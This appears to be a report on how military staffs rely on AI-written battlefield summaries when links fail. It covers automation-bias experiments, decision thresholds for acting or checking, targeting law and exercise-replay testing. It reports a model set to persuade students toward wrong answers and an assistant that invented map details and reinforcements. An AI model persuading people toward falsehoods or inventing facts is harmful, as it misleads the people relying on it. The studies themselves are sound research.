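Suppose the officer had written down a view on each point before reading the statement. On the 80 points where the software was right, the officer was already right on 60 and corrected 16 of the other 20, a relative AI reliance of 80 per cent. On the 20 points where the software was wrong, the officer was right beforehand on 12 and kept the right answer on 5 of those, a relative self-reliance of 42 per cent. So the software caused seven of the 15 accepted errors, and the officer would have made the other eight anyway. The officer would have been right on 72 points without the software, on 80 by accepting everything in the statement, and on 81 by judging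 each point after reading it.

### What people say and what they do

A questionnaire about trust is much cheaper than an exercise with umpires, but people's answers can differ from how they behave. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave 123 students two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. The students answered, then discussed five of the questions by text with a since-retired OpenAI model instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the student.

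| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its fifth answer | Rating of how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 4.1 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 2.5 |

The students in the bottom row rated the model poorly, but most still followed it. Some would have switched by chance, because the researchers had picked questions on which the students were unsure. The researchers put the chance rate at about 40 per cent, so the model's influence was smaller than 61 per cent suggests, but it persisted after four errors in four conversations.

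People's accounts of how much they check summaries are also unreliable. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that some users said they always verified what a language model wrote, but also admitted to relying uncritically on its summaries. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which a person's general tendency to trust did not predict how much they relied on an AI system. A headquarters would learn more by logging how often staff open the reports behind a summary than by asking them whether they do.

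### The CAE and Dstl experiment

The simulation company CAE and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tested how a language model assistant affects busy people. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), ten CAE employees with no military experience guarded a simulated waterfront site. They directed a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle, first to identify each threat and then to deal with it.

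Each participant did four ten-minute sessions. In low-demand sessions, five threats appeared one after another, and in high-demand sessions, fourteen appeared, some at the same time. The assistant was available in half the sessions. One model wrote an overall plan at the start, which participants did not see, and another turned it into a suggested next step within about ten seconds of any change. A third model answered typed questions.

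| | Low demand, no assistant | Low demand, assistant | High demand, no assistant | High demand, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Average time before investigation | 41 s | 48 s | 73 s | 73 s |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 39 | 51 | 66 | 71 |
| Trust rating | | 70 | | 52.5 |

The assistant brought no measurable gain. Under high demand, people with the assistant investigated about two fewer of the fourteen threats, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006). The rise in workload could be due to chance. Price and colleagues conclude that the assistant did not inhibit performance, which fits the resolution figures. In a headquarters, though, the threats nobody has investigated are the most likely to surprise the commander.

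The likely reason, based on eye-tracking data, is that the assistant drew attention away from the simulation. Participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's window, and about a quarter less time watching the simulation than they did without the assistant. They looked at the window for 92 seconds when busy and 109 seconds when idle, a difference that could be due to chance. They could spare this attention when demand was low, but when it was high, they left threats uninvestigated as a result. The suggestions appeared as dense text in a separate window, and participants asked roughly one detailed question per session.

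Trust ratings fell by a quarter between low and high demand, but the time participants spent on the assistant hardly changed, so here too reported trust did not match behaviour. It is also unclear whether the fall in trust was justified, because the researchers thought most of the suggestions credible but did not measure their accuracy. They did notice that the assistant made some things up. It placed the main entrance on the north side, next to an access road, where the map showed water. When a participant asked whether more armed units could come, it said they could, though there was only one.

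The study tested only ten novices, all from the company that built the system, so its evidence is weak. Some of the paper's F statistics also cannot produce the p-values printed beside them, although the direct comparisons between conditions, including the one for investigated threats, are consistent. The assistant recommended actions instead of summarising reports, so the finding that applies to summaries is that an extra block of text takes attention away from a map that users need to watch.

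### Soldiers, analysts and air battle managers

Summaries did help in an experiment where the whole task was reading. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 29 German soldiers 50 news articles and 30 minutes to answer a commander's questions about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. Fourteen had software that answered questions about the articles and shortened each one to between a third and half of its length. The other fifteen had a keyword search and the opening words of each paragraph.

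The soldiers with the AI tools scored over six and a half points higher than those without them on 21 items worth one to three points each, measured against the answers of seven experienced analysts. They gained mainly on short factual questions, such as how many people had been injured, and not significantly on questions that needed an argument. Their probability estimates were also closer to the analysts', but they were no more confident in those estimates than the soldiers without the tools. Both groups were less confident than the analysts, who had taken nearly four hours on average.

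The comparison with CAE suggests that a summary helps when it replaces other reading and hurts when it adds to it. A commander who would otherwise read thirty reports is in the same position as the soldiers, while an operations officer who already follows the radio and the map may be closer to the CAE participants.

The German tool failed on two trick questions. One was which other nations had joined the US air strike after the gas attack. The correct answer was "none", but the AI search found a passage that looked like an answer and returned it. An officer who asked at 10:30 which enemy units were in C's area could get the same sort of reply, even though nobody would know.

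The US Air Force has made claims about software that proposes courses of action to air battle managers, based on its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). *Air Force Experiments With AI Boosts Battle Management Speed Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that in the second sprint the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. The third sprint was held in Las Vegas with Canadian and British operators. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, as saying that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48 per cent were viable. The software took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's courses of action were viable.

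The comparison sets the best machine against typical human performance, and it measures the quality of the advice rather than how people used it. The Air Force doesn't count the bad recommendations that operators accepted or the good ones they refused, but it does report that their trust grew. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began as a sceptic and came to treat the output as a starting point, calling some of it "about 80% solutions". That is a sensible way to use such advice, but it depends on the operator finding the other 20 per cent. The organisers saw no hallucinations. Staff introduced the weather by hand because the simulation could not.

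People also come to rely on software when it produces more options than they can check. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that in the second sprint two vendors' systems each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, and that about 70 per cent of one vendor's recommendations were valid before a fix that would have raised the figure above 90. That rate of output is about 300 options per problem, of which some 90 would be faulty at 70 per cent validity. Nobody can read 300 options in the three minutes available for each problem, so the operator relies on the software's ranking, even if policy requires a human to make the choice.

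### Experience with AI

People with a little knowledge of AI may be easier to sway than people with none. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave an identification that was randomly right or wrong, and people could change their answer.

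After AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched their answers 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for those with a modest background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak in the middle group to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. The switching rate shows how much the advice influenced people but not how often it misled them, because it also counts people who corrected a mistake after right advice.

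Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same test on 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). Only about half of those easier rounds contained wrong advice, so the chance of being misled by it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

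They also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make under-reliance by far the more common fault. That figure is doubtful because the count appears to treat people who had already given the right answer, and so had nothing to switch, as having rejected the advice. With five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of getting AI advice, 702 people would get it in about 1,560 easy rounds. The total of 1,592 is close to that, so it seems to include rounds in which a person agreed with the advice from the start.

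The finding on over-reliance is better supported, but it does not establish that training caused the difference. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public was surveyed in 2022, three years before them. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against the public's 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. The gap in over-reliance remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this. Horowitz told Defense One that training could reduce automation bias but that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

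Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. A note that a less tested local model wrote the summary may therefore influence trained officers but have little effect on others.

### What pushes reliance up and down

People check a system's output less carefully after it has been right several times in a row. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, students whose model had been right four times accepted a false answer from it on the fifth question 96 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when an aid's accuracy was constantly high than when it varied. But such a run is weaker evidence than it seems. Software that gets one statement in ten wrong still has a 4 per cent chance of getting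 thirty in a row right, so thirty successes rule out little more than error rates above about 10 per cent.

Good prose can persuade readers whether or not it is true. Jones and colleagues found no sign that students resisted false arguments better than true ones. On the last question, the model persuaded them 82 per cent of the time when it argued for a falsehood and 76 per cent when it argued for the truth, a difference that could be due to chance. In another of their experiments, people adopted a language model's answer 83 per cent of the time and a human adviser's 65 per cent.

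Style can also make people trust a system less than it deserves. In *CRiDiT* (2026), structure, clarity and tone affected how reliable people thought a text was even when its content was correct, and one participant wrote that misusing precise terms "destroys trust" in professional work. An officer might lose confidence in a summary that called a battalion a regiment, even if the mistake did not affect the reported location of the tanks.

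People also rely more on software when a judgement is hard or hurried. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where they saw less of the aircraft or had less time. The soldiers in the augmented-reality experiment likewise relied most on the software's estimate when they could see least.

Staffs that rely on summaries also gradually lose practice at working without them. In CTC Sentinel (2025), Nicholas Clark, a retired Army colonel who taught statistics at West Point, argued that planners who hand planning to a language model lose the understanding that planning gives them, and with it the ability to adapt when events change. He cites a study in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed the least brain engagement and increasingly copied and pasted. Clark's argument is an opinion, and the study tested essay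 writing rather than military planning. Still, a staff that has not built a picture from raw reports for a year will be slow to do so when the software fails and to notice when it is wrong.

A single visible mistake can also lead people to rely on a system too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which distrust rose after a system failed once, even if it was normally very reliable, and some users in the hallucination study stopped using language models altogether. If the officer in the worked count also stopped using them, the number of correct judgements would fall from 81 to 72.

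People have died both because operators relied too much on automated systems and because they relied too little. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence batteries caused three deaths after their automated identification erred, partly because established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

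### Trust learned on good links

A summary looks the same after a link fails, so trust in it falls more slowly than its accuracy. Suppose 95 per cent of its statements are right while every battalion reports, and 70 per cent once C is lost. Suppose also that the commander judges the software by its last 40 statements and learns at once whether each was right. Five statements after the failure, the record would stand at

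(35 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.70) / 40 ≈ 0.92

The commander would expect about one error in twelve and get three in ten.

A real commander would be worse off, because C cannot send the reports that would expose a wrong statement about its area. Jones and colleagues tested a similar condition by withholding the right answers from participants. People then adopted the always-wrong model's answer 48 per cent of the time and the always-right model's 38 per cent, so they had not learned which model to believe. When participants were given the right answers, the figures were 21 and 67 per cent respectively.

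Commanders can also rely on summaries too little. Once communications are restored, a commander who acted on a bad summary during the outage may discount the good ones that follow, since nothing on the page distinguishes them from the bad one.

A staff can keep a separate accuracy record for each state of the link instead of averaging them. The record for outages will be short. If 14 of 20 statements written during outages turned out right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 85 per cent. Even so, that record is a better guide during an outage than a figure from periods when the link was working.

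### Remedies and what they cost

Most remedies require attention, and the CAE participants had the least to spare when the threats came fastest. So it matters whether a remedy takes time during the crisis or in a quiet period before or after it.

Explaining a system to its user during a crisis takes time. In *The Risks, Challenges, and Potential Opportunities With GenAI*, Schaefer, Tomaselli and colleagues (2026) recommend the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues published in 2018. Situation awareness means noticing what is around you, understanding it and projecting what comes next. Under this model, a system shows matching information about itself at each of these three levels.

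| Level | What the system shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current status, actions and plans | "Local model writing since 10:22. No reports from C since 10:05." |
| 2 | Its reasoning | "A's report may repeat C's, because its origin is unrecorded." |
| 3 | Its projections | "Tanks up to 11 km away, rising by 1 km every three minutes." |

Schaefer and colleagues, who work mainly for the US Army, report no experiment. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, showing people similar examples, the features behind a recommendation or the system's uncertainty made no difference to how appropriately they relied on the system, and several studies found that explanations increased over-reliance. One likely reason is that readers can take an explanation as a sign of quality without following it. Level 1 looks the safest to adopt because ordinary code can produce it, it takes a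 few seconds to read, and it reports facts that an officer can act on. Level 2 is riskier if a language model writes it, because it would add more fluent prose.

Making people judge before they see the advice, or before they can accept it, worked better. Raees and Papangelis list this "cognitive forcing" among the methods that improved reliance, along with getting a second opinion. But 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people, and seven simulated the AI. The students in Jones and colleagues' study also committed to an answer first, and most of them still gave it up. Judging first therefore protects people who have grounds for their view, since each extra ten points of confidence in the students' first answer cut the odds of being swayed by about 11 per cent.

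The commander at 10:30 has little evidence apart from the summary. An intelligence officer who has read C's messages has more, and could write down where the tanks are and what C's silence might mean before opening the draft. If that takes two minutes, doing it for every hourly summary would take 48 minutes of an officer's time each day. A staff without that much time could do it only when a battalion is out of contact.

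Feedback has the clearest experimental support, because in Jones and colleagues' work only the people who received it could tell a good adviser from a bad one. It takes staff time after the event. When C's backlog arrives at 11:00, an officer can compare the 10:30 summary with what C's scouts saw and enter the result under "lost". Checking ten statements at three minutes each would take half an hour. However, the students in the experiment learned the answer within moments, and nobody has shown that feedback hours or days later works as well on a tired staff. Feedback did not fully protect the students either, as the 61 per cent in the bottom row of their results shows.

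Training with failures would take exercise time. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defence, and recommends training, better design and better procedures. Lyell and Coiera's review found that people kept a closer watch on aids whose accuracy varied, which is a reason to expect that practice with imperfect software would help. The cadets' results also suggest this but do not prove it.

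An exercise in which half the summary's statements are false would teach officers to ignore a system that is usually right. It would be better to keep the summaries accurate while the links work, then cut off one battalion without warning and let errors appear where its reports are missing. Officers who went through this a few times could learn to check which battalion has stopped reporting before reading anything else. The umpires would have to retract every planted statement at the end, in case one had entered a real database.

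## Deciding whether to act on a summary, check it or wait

Training can teach officers to look for the silent battalion first, but at 10:30 the brigade commander still has to decide whether to act on the summary, take time to check it, or wait for more reports. The best choice depends on how likely the summary is to be true, how much a success would gain, and how much harm a mistake would do.

### The threshold for acting

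Suppose that acting on a true statement gains an amount B and acting on a false one loses an amount L, both compared with doing nothing. B therefore includes any harm that doing nothing would have allowed. If the statement is true with probability p, the average result of acting is

pB − (1 − p)L

This is above zero when

p > L/(B + L)

If the loss from a mistake is four times the gain from a success, then B = 1, L = 4 and the threshold is 4/5, or 80 per cent. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. Only the ratio matters, so a staff can judge how large the loss would be relative to the gain without valuing either one separately.

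Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give Pauker and Kassirer's version, 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating someone without the disease. This equals L/(B + L) with H in place of L. They warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit. An officer would make a similar mistake by rating an attack as more likely because it would be disastrous, then counting the disaster again in B.

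### What a check is worth

If a check is always right, a commander who checks first acts only when the statement is true, so the average result is pB before subtracting the loss from the delay. At p = 0.9, acting at once gives an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, and checking first gives 0.9. The check therefore adds (1 − 0.9) × 4 = 0.4, and the commander should make it if the loss from the delay is smaller than that.

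Below the threshold the commander would not have acted at all, so a perfect check is worth the whole of pB.

| Chance the statement is true | Acting at once | Checking first | Most the delay can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 70% | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Checking is worth most at the threshold, where the commander is most torn, and almost nothing at 99 per cent.

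The same statement can need a check for one purpose and not for another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in AI agents that act on stored facts, in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* In their example, an agent can send printed documents to a shipping address saved sixty days ago without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. They also show that a check has value only if its result could change the decision. In simulated software tasks, a program that chose its checks this way spent 33.9 per cent less on checking than a fixed rule with the same information, and its safety gate approved no harmful actions under either method. A headquarters has far less reliable estimates, but its staff can still ask before each check what they would do differently if the statement proved wrong.

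### When the link fails

A failed link makes checking more valuable but also harder. Under the earlier assumption, 95 per cent of a summary's statements are right while every battalion reports, and 70 per cent once C is lost. With B = 1 and L = 4, a perfect check is worth 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 while the links work. A radio call to C takes a minute and might subtract 0.05 from that value, so it is worth making.

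Once C is lost, 70 per cent is below the threshold for acting, and a perfect check is worth 0.7. Nobody can call C, but a drone is still worth sending if the loss from its flight time is 0.5. If fog grounds the drone and the loss from sending a foot patrol would be 0.9, the commander should neither act nor send the patrol. Besides the delay, the commander has to count the risk that a drone may not come back.

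Waiting helps only if new information might arrive. If C has an even chance of regaining radio contact within ten minutes, waiting that long is worth half as much as a perfect check, or 0.35, before accounting for the harm done by the delay. The existing sightings also become more out of date, so a commander who waits and hears nothing ends up with a worse picture.

### Checks that can be wrong

For imperfect tests, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give two further thresholds. Let r be the chance that a check confirms a true statement and s the chance that it exposes a false one. Checking can change the decision only if p lies between

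(1 − s)L / [(1 − s)L + rB] and sL / [sL + (1 − r)B]

If r and s are both 0.9, B = 1 and L = 4, these limits are 31 and 97 per cent. Below 31 per cent, a confirmation would not raise the probability to the 80 per cent the commander needs to act, and above 97 per cent, a contradiction would not lower it below 80. At p = 0.9, this check is worth 0.27, compared with 0.4 for a perfect one.

The stakes can also make such a check useless. At p = 0.9, a confirmation raises the odds that the statement is true from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. If a mistake would do more than 81 times as much harm as a success would do good, even a confirmed statement does not justify acting. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that as the harm from an error rises, the best choice can move from acting, to checking, to declining without a check. In the last case, the staff needs a better check or a less dangerous action.

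A check that relies on the summary's own source is worth less than it seems. If the brigade asks A about the tanks and there is an even chance that A will only repeat what it heard from C, the check's value falls by half, to about 0.14. If A always repeats C, the value is zero, because A will say yes whether or not the tanks are there. Review by an officer who approves every summary has no value for the same reason.

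Several programs checking one text can also share a mistake. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a proposal for checking AI-produced research, has people review the claims on which the tools disagree or reach no conclusion. The paper notes that a claim every tool misreads in the same way will not be flagged, and that only a person who knows what the claim meant will notice the error. In the brigade, that person is C's scout or whoever took the scout's message.

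Marking uncertainty in the right place can help staff decide what to check. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people whose software marked its uncertainty about each whole answer reported searching the internet for 51 per cent of its wrong answers and 40 per cent of its right ones. With marks on individual words, or in the baseline condition, search rates for wrong and right answers did not differ significantly. Even with whole-answer marks, people reported no search for about half of the wrong answers.

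### Three decisions at 10:30

By the earlier calculation, there was an 84 per cent chance that C was under attack at 10:30. C's scouts had last reported tanks at the crossroads at 09:58. The commander could send a drone, move the reserve towards C, or fire artillery at the crossroads. The gains and losses below are invented, and only the two figures in the same row can be compared with each other.

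| Decision | Statement it depends on | Chance it is true | B | L | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a drone to C's area | C is under attack | 84% | 10 | 1 | 9% | Send it |
| Move the reserve to C | C is under attack | 84% | 2 | 3 | 60% | Move it |
| Fire on the crossroads | Tanks are still there | 69% at most | 1 | 19 | 95% | Hold fire |

The 69 per cent comes from applying the one-hour half-life assumed earlier for a halted column to a sighting 32 minutes old. It is lower if the scouts may have been mistaken. The loss of 19 covers only harm to the brigade, such as shells landing on C's scouts or the enemy finding the guns. Harm to civilians needs separate treatment.

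The decision about the reserve is the closest. A perfect check would be worth 0.16 × 3 = 0.48, about a quarter of what the reserve gains by arriving in time. If waiting for the drone's pictures would lose less than that, the reserve should wait. The commander could also move the reserve halfway, to a junction from which it can still turn back. Suppose this lowers B to 1.5 and L to 1. At 84 per cent, the full move is slightly better, with an average result of 1.2 against 1.1. At 64 per cent, the figure when C first fell silent, the halfway move is much better, at 0.6 against 0.2.

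The choice also depends on numbers that the staff may not have. If a storm had raised C's ordinary failure rate to 50 per cent, the chance of an attack at 10:30 would be about 51 per cent. The commander would still send the drone, and the halfway move would still be worthwhile, but the full move would not.

C turned out not to be under attack. The reserve would have moved for nothing, which should happen about one time in six when the probability of an attack is 84 per cent. The artillery would have fired on a crossroads that the tanks had left 18 minutes earlier.

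### Where the numbers mislead

The rule works only if the probability is accurate. With B = 1 and L = 4, acting on a statement marked 90 per cent appears to gain 0.5 on average. If such statements are actually right 75 per cent of the time, acting on them loses 0.25. It is hardest to verify that software meets a high threshold. To show with the usual 95 per cent confidence that it is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time, a staff would need 59 right statements in a row, all written during outages like the present one.

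People also rarely use the threshold that the formula gives. De Rooij and colleagues found that doctors typically wanted to be 20 to 50 per cent sure of tuberculosis before treating it, while calculations put the threshold at 2 to 3 per cent. Doctors may give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating, or the calculations may omit things doctors rightly consider. One South African study gave doctors invented cases with different probabilities and worked out their thresholds from their answers. A headquarters could do the same with its commander on a quiet day and discuss any surprising results before a crisis.

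Checking a summary cannot remove all doubt. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a fair coin. Thousands of tosses will show that heads comes up half the time, but they will not help anyone predict the next toss. Predicting where an enemy will move involves some of the same uncertainty. A drone can find the tanks, but a commander who waits to be certain of their next move will act too late.

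### What the law adds before anyone fires

The law of armed conflict regulates the third decision more strictly than the first two. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Article 57(2) requires attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is neither civilians nor civilian objects. Article 50 treats a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian, and Article 52 applies the same presumption to buildings such as schools and houses. An attack is also unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

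The treaty sets no percentage for doubt. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that the acceptable amount depends on what is at stake. In their formula, an attack is justified when

value of the intended effect × its probability > value of the unintended harm × its probability

The formula reduces to the threshold rule, with L as the harm to protected people, if the weapon would do its damage whether or not the target is what the attacker thinks it is, and that damage would achieve the intended effect. Schmitt and Schauss say that nobody should apply the formula mechanically, and they don't give a threshold.

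The legal scholar Adil Haque is stricter. By one account of his position, an attacker must always reasonably believe, on decisive evidence, that the target is lawful. Above that minimum, the certainty required rises quickly as the target's value falls, because killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop someone who may kill. The British manual is looser in one respect, since it gives a person the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Under the manual, this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

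These positions agree that an attacker may not act on speculation, but they differ on how much doubt a valuable target can justify. A staff cannot settle that question by comparing civilian deaths with minutes saved in a table. Even when such a comparison favours firing at once, the attacker still has a duty to check the target if a check is feasible.

Failed communications links affect which precautions are feasible. Algeria declared that feasible precautions depend on the circumstances, information and means available at the time, as recorded under *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. If C's radio is dead, it is not feasible to call C, but it is usually feasible to send a drone that can reach the crossroads in ten minutes. Charles Trumbull, a law professor, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing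 Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that the law judges commanders on the information they have or reasonably should have. That standard is awkward where a correction was already on file, as it was before the Minab strike.

Trumbull also shows why one accuracy figure is not enough. He imagines a drone that correctly identifies 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but mistakes one in ten school buses for an armoured vehicle. If it meets ten buses for every armoured vehicle, about half of its attacks would hit buses. Using the drone at night would reduce the harm of a mistake, because a school bus is unlikely to have children on it then. Barring it from flying near schools would reduce the chance of a mistake, because it would seldom meet the buses parked there.

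### The dispute over speed and verification

Supporters of these systems argue that delay also kills people. In remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days, and that humans will always decide what to shoot. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told ABC17 News that AI is greatly speeding up the cycle of observing and deciding, in which the faster side has the advantage. Task & Purpose reports that the retired general Joseph Votel favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people.

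Matei and Reed (2025) argue in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* that commanders have a poor picture without software. They describe planners who reconcile spreadsheets by hand, briefings that lag behind events, and command posts that use only a small fraction of their data. The fair comparison for a machine-written summary is therefore a tired officer's summary of the same reports, which also contains mistakes. If the decision cannot wait, a summary that is 80 per cent reliable now can be better than one that is 90 per cent reliable in two hours.

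Critics say people approve the software's output faster than they can check it. On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* warns that somebody could approve a partly invented intelligence assessment in seconds.

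The commission opened with a case from Kirkuk in 2004. Two young men were firing a machine gun from a car, and the American squad leader Nick Ellison had his soldiers in position to shoot. Ellison saw panic in one man's face and ordered them to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A situation summary reading "two men firing a machine gun from a car" would have been accurate, but it would have omitted the panic that led Ellison to hold fire.

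Not all the witnesses blamed AI. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said AI can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in satellite images. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, cared less about how autonomous a system is than about how it fails and whether anyone can audit it afterwards. The panel was still one-sided. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, none of them a serving officer.

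Commanders disagree about how fast to move with AI. Admiral Frank Bradley of Special Operations Command said troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force, while an unnamed Pentagon official described tools meant to speed up strikes (AP, *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution*, 2026).

Neither advocates nor critics have a measured error rate. Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon verifies the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, and Tech Policy Press reports that the department could not determine whether AI had played a part in strikes that reportedly killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. Without an error rate, advocates can prove that the process is faster but not that it is as accurate, and critics cannot show how often the terrible cases they cite occur.

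Some of the time saved could go into checking. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report 13,000 strikes in 38 days in the war with Iran, or about one every four minutes. Checking each of the first day's 1,000 targets for 20 minutes would have taken 333 hours, or about 14 people on duty at all times that day. That is a small staff for a campaign of this size, although a short check may not find a nine-year-old error. Kane and Chaudhry add that haste can defeat its own purpose, because operators bypass systems whose failures nobody has mapped.

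The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University takes a middle position, accepting that AI can help commanders but advising them to decide when, where and in what context their forces may use it. It also advises them to qualify operators, record errors, and prepare their forces to change the software's settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. For the brigade, this could mean a standing order that when a battalion goes silent, staff may send drones and make reversible moves based on a summary, but must have a fresh observation before they fire. Staff could write the order in minutes beforehand, and would not have to work out a threshold at 10:30.

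### Acting on intent without a shared picture

Mission command, which the US Army has adopted as doctrine, reduces the need for the summary because a commander explains the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. Matei and Reed call the uneven spread of information between levels of command an advantage, because each commander needs only part of the picture. They cite research finding that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. They also warn that a very clear picture at headquarters can tempt senior officers to manage every tactical decision.

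Suppose C's orders were to keep the enemy off the northern road until noon and to fall back to the river if it could not. These orders let C's commander keep fighting without the brigade's summary when the link fails. They also help the brigade's staff, who can expect C to be either near the road or on its way to the river and can send the drone there first.

This works only if subordinates are capable, trust their commander and understand the purpose, and Matei and Reed offer a framework but do not test it. They still want software to condense reports. In their opening scene, a Ukrainian intelligence officer calls in a strike on a suspected armoured column after software suggests that the place may be an artillery staging point, "without needing full feeds". They present this as an example of efficiency, but the officer acted on a machine's inference without looking at the evidence behind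 it.

Some decisions also stay with the brigade even when battalions act on its commander's intent. The brigade has one reserve for all its battalions, and C's commander cannot know whether A needs it more. The brigade also has to coordinate artillery fire, because a battalion that moves on its own initiative may be in the line of fire. C's commander can decide alone to chase the tanks north, but the brigade's gunners will not know that C has left.

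## Testing summary systems and the official rules for them

A commander who lets staff use a summary to send drones but not to open fire is guessing how often summaries are wrong when a battalion has stopped reporting. A headquarters can measure that error rate if it has a recording of an exercise in which umpires knew where every unit was.

### Replaying an exercise with broken links

The recording must include the ground truth, which is the position and condition of every friendly and enemy unit minute by minute. It must also include the message traffic, with the time of each observation and the time and route of each message. Testers feed the messages to the software as they would have arrived, keep every summary it writes, and compare the summaries with the ground truth. They can then rerun the same morning and change only the communications links.

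| Run | What the testers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliver every message on time | Which errors the software makes with full information |
| 2 | Hold back C's messages for 20 minutes | Whether it dates sightings by observation or by arrival |
| 3 | Cut off a battalion under attack for an hour | Whether readers find out that the battalion is silent |
| 4 | Cut off a battalion in a quiet sector for an hour | Whether it treats every silence as an attack |
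| 5 | Send one of C's sightings again through A | Whether it counts one sighting twice |
| 6 | Cut the link to the data centre | How the local model compares with the large one |
| 7 | Restore the links and deliver the backlog out of order | Whether it corrects its earlier statements |

If the software does well in run 1 and badly in run 3, the cut in communications explains the difference, because nothing else changed. The testers should write the schedule of cuts beforehand and keep it from the developers and the readers. Cutting communications for half an hour imitates jamming better than dropping every other message. A model can write different texts from the same reports, so the testers should also repeat each run a few times.

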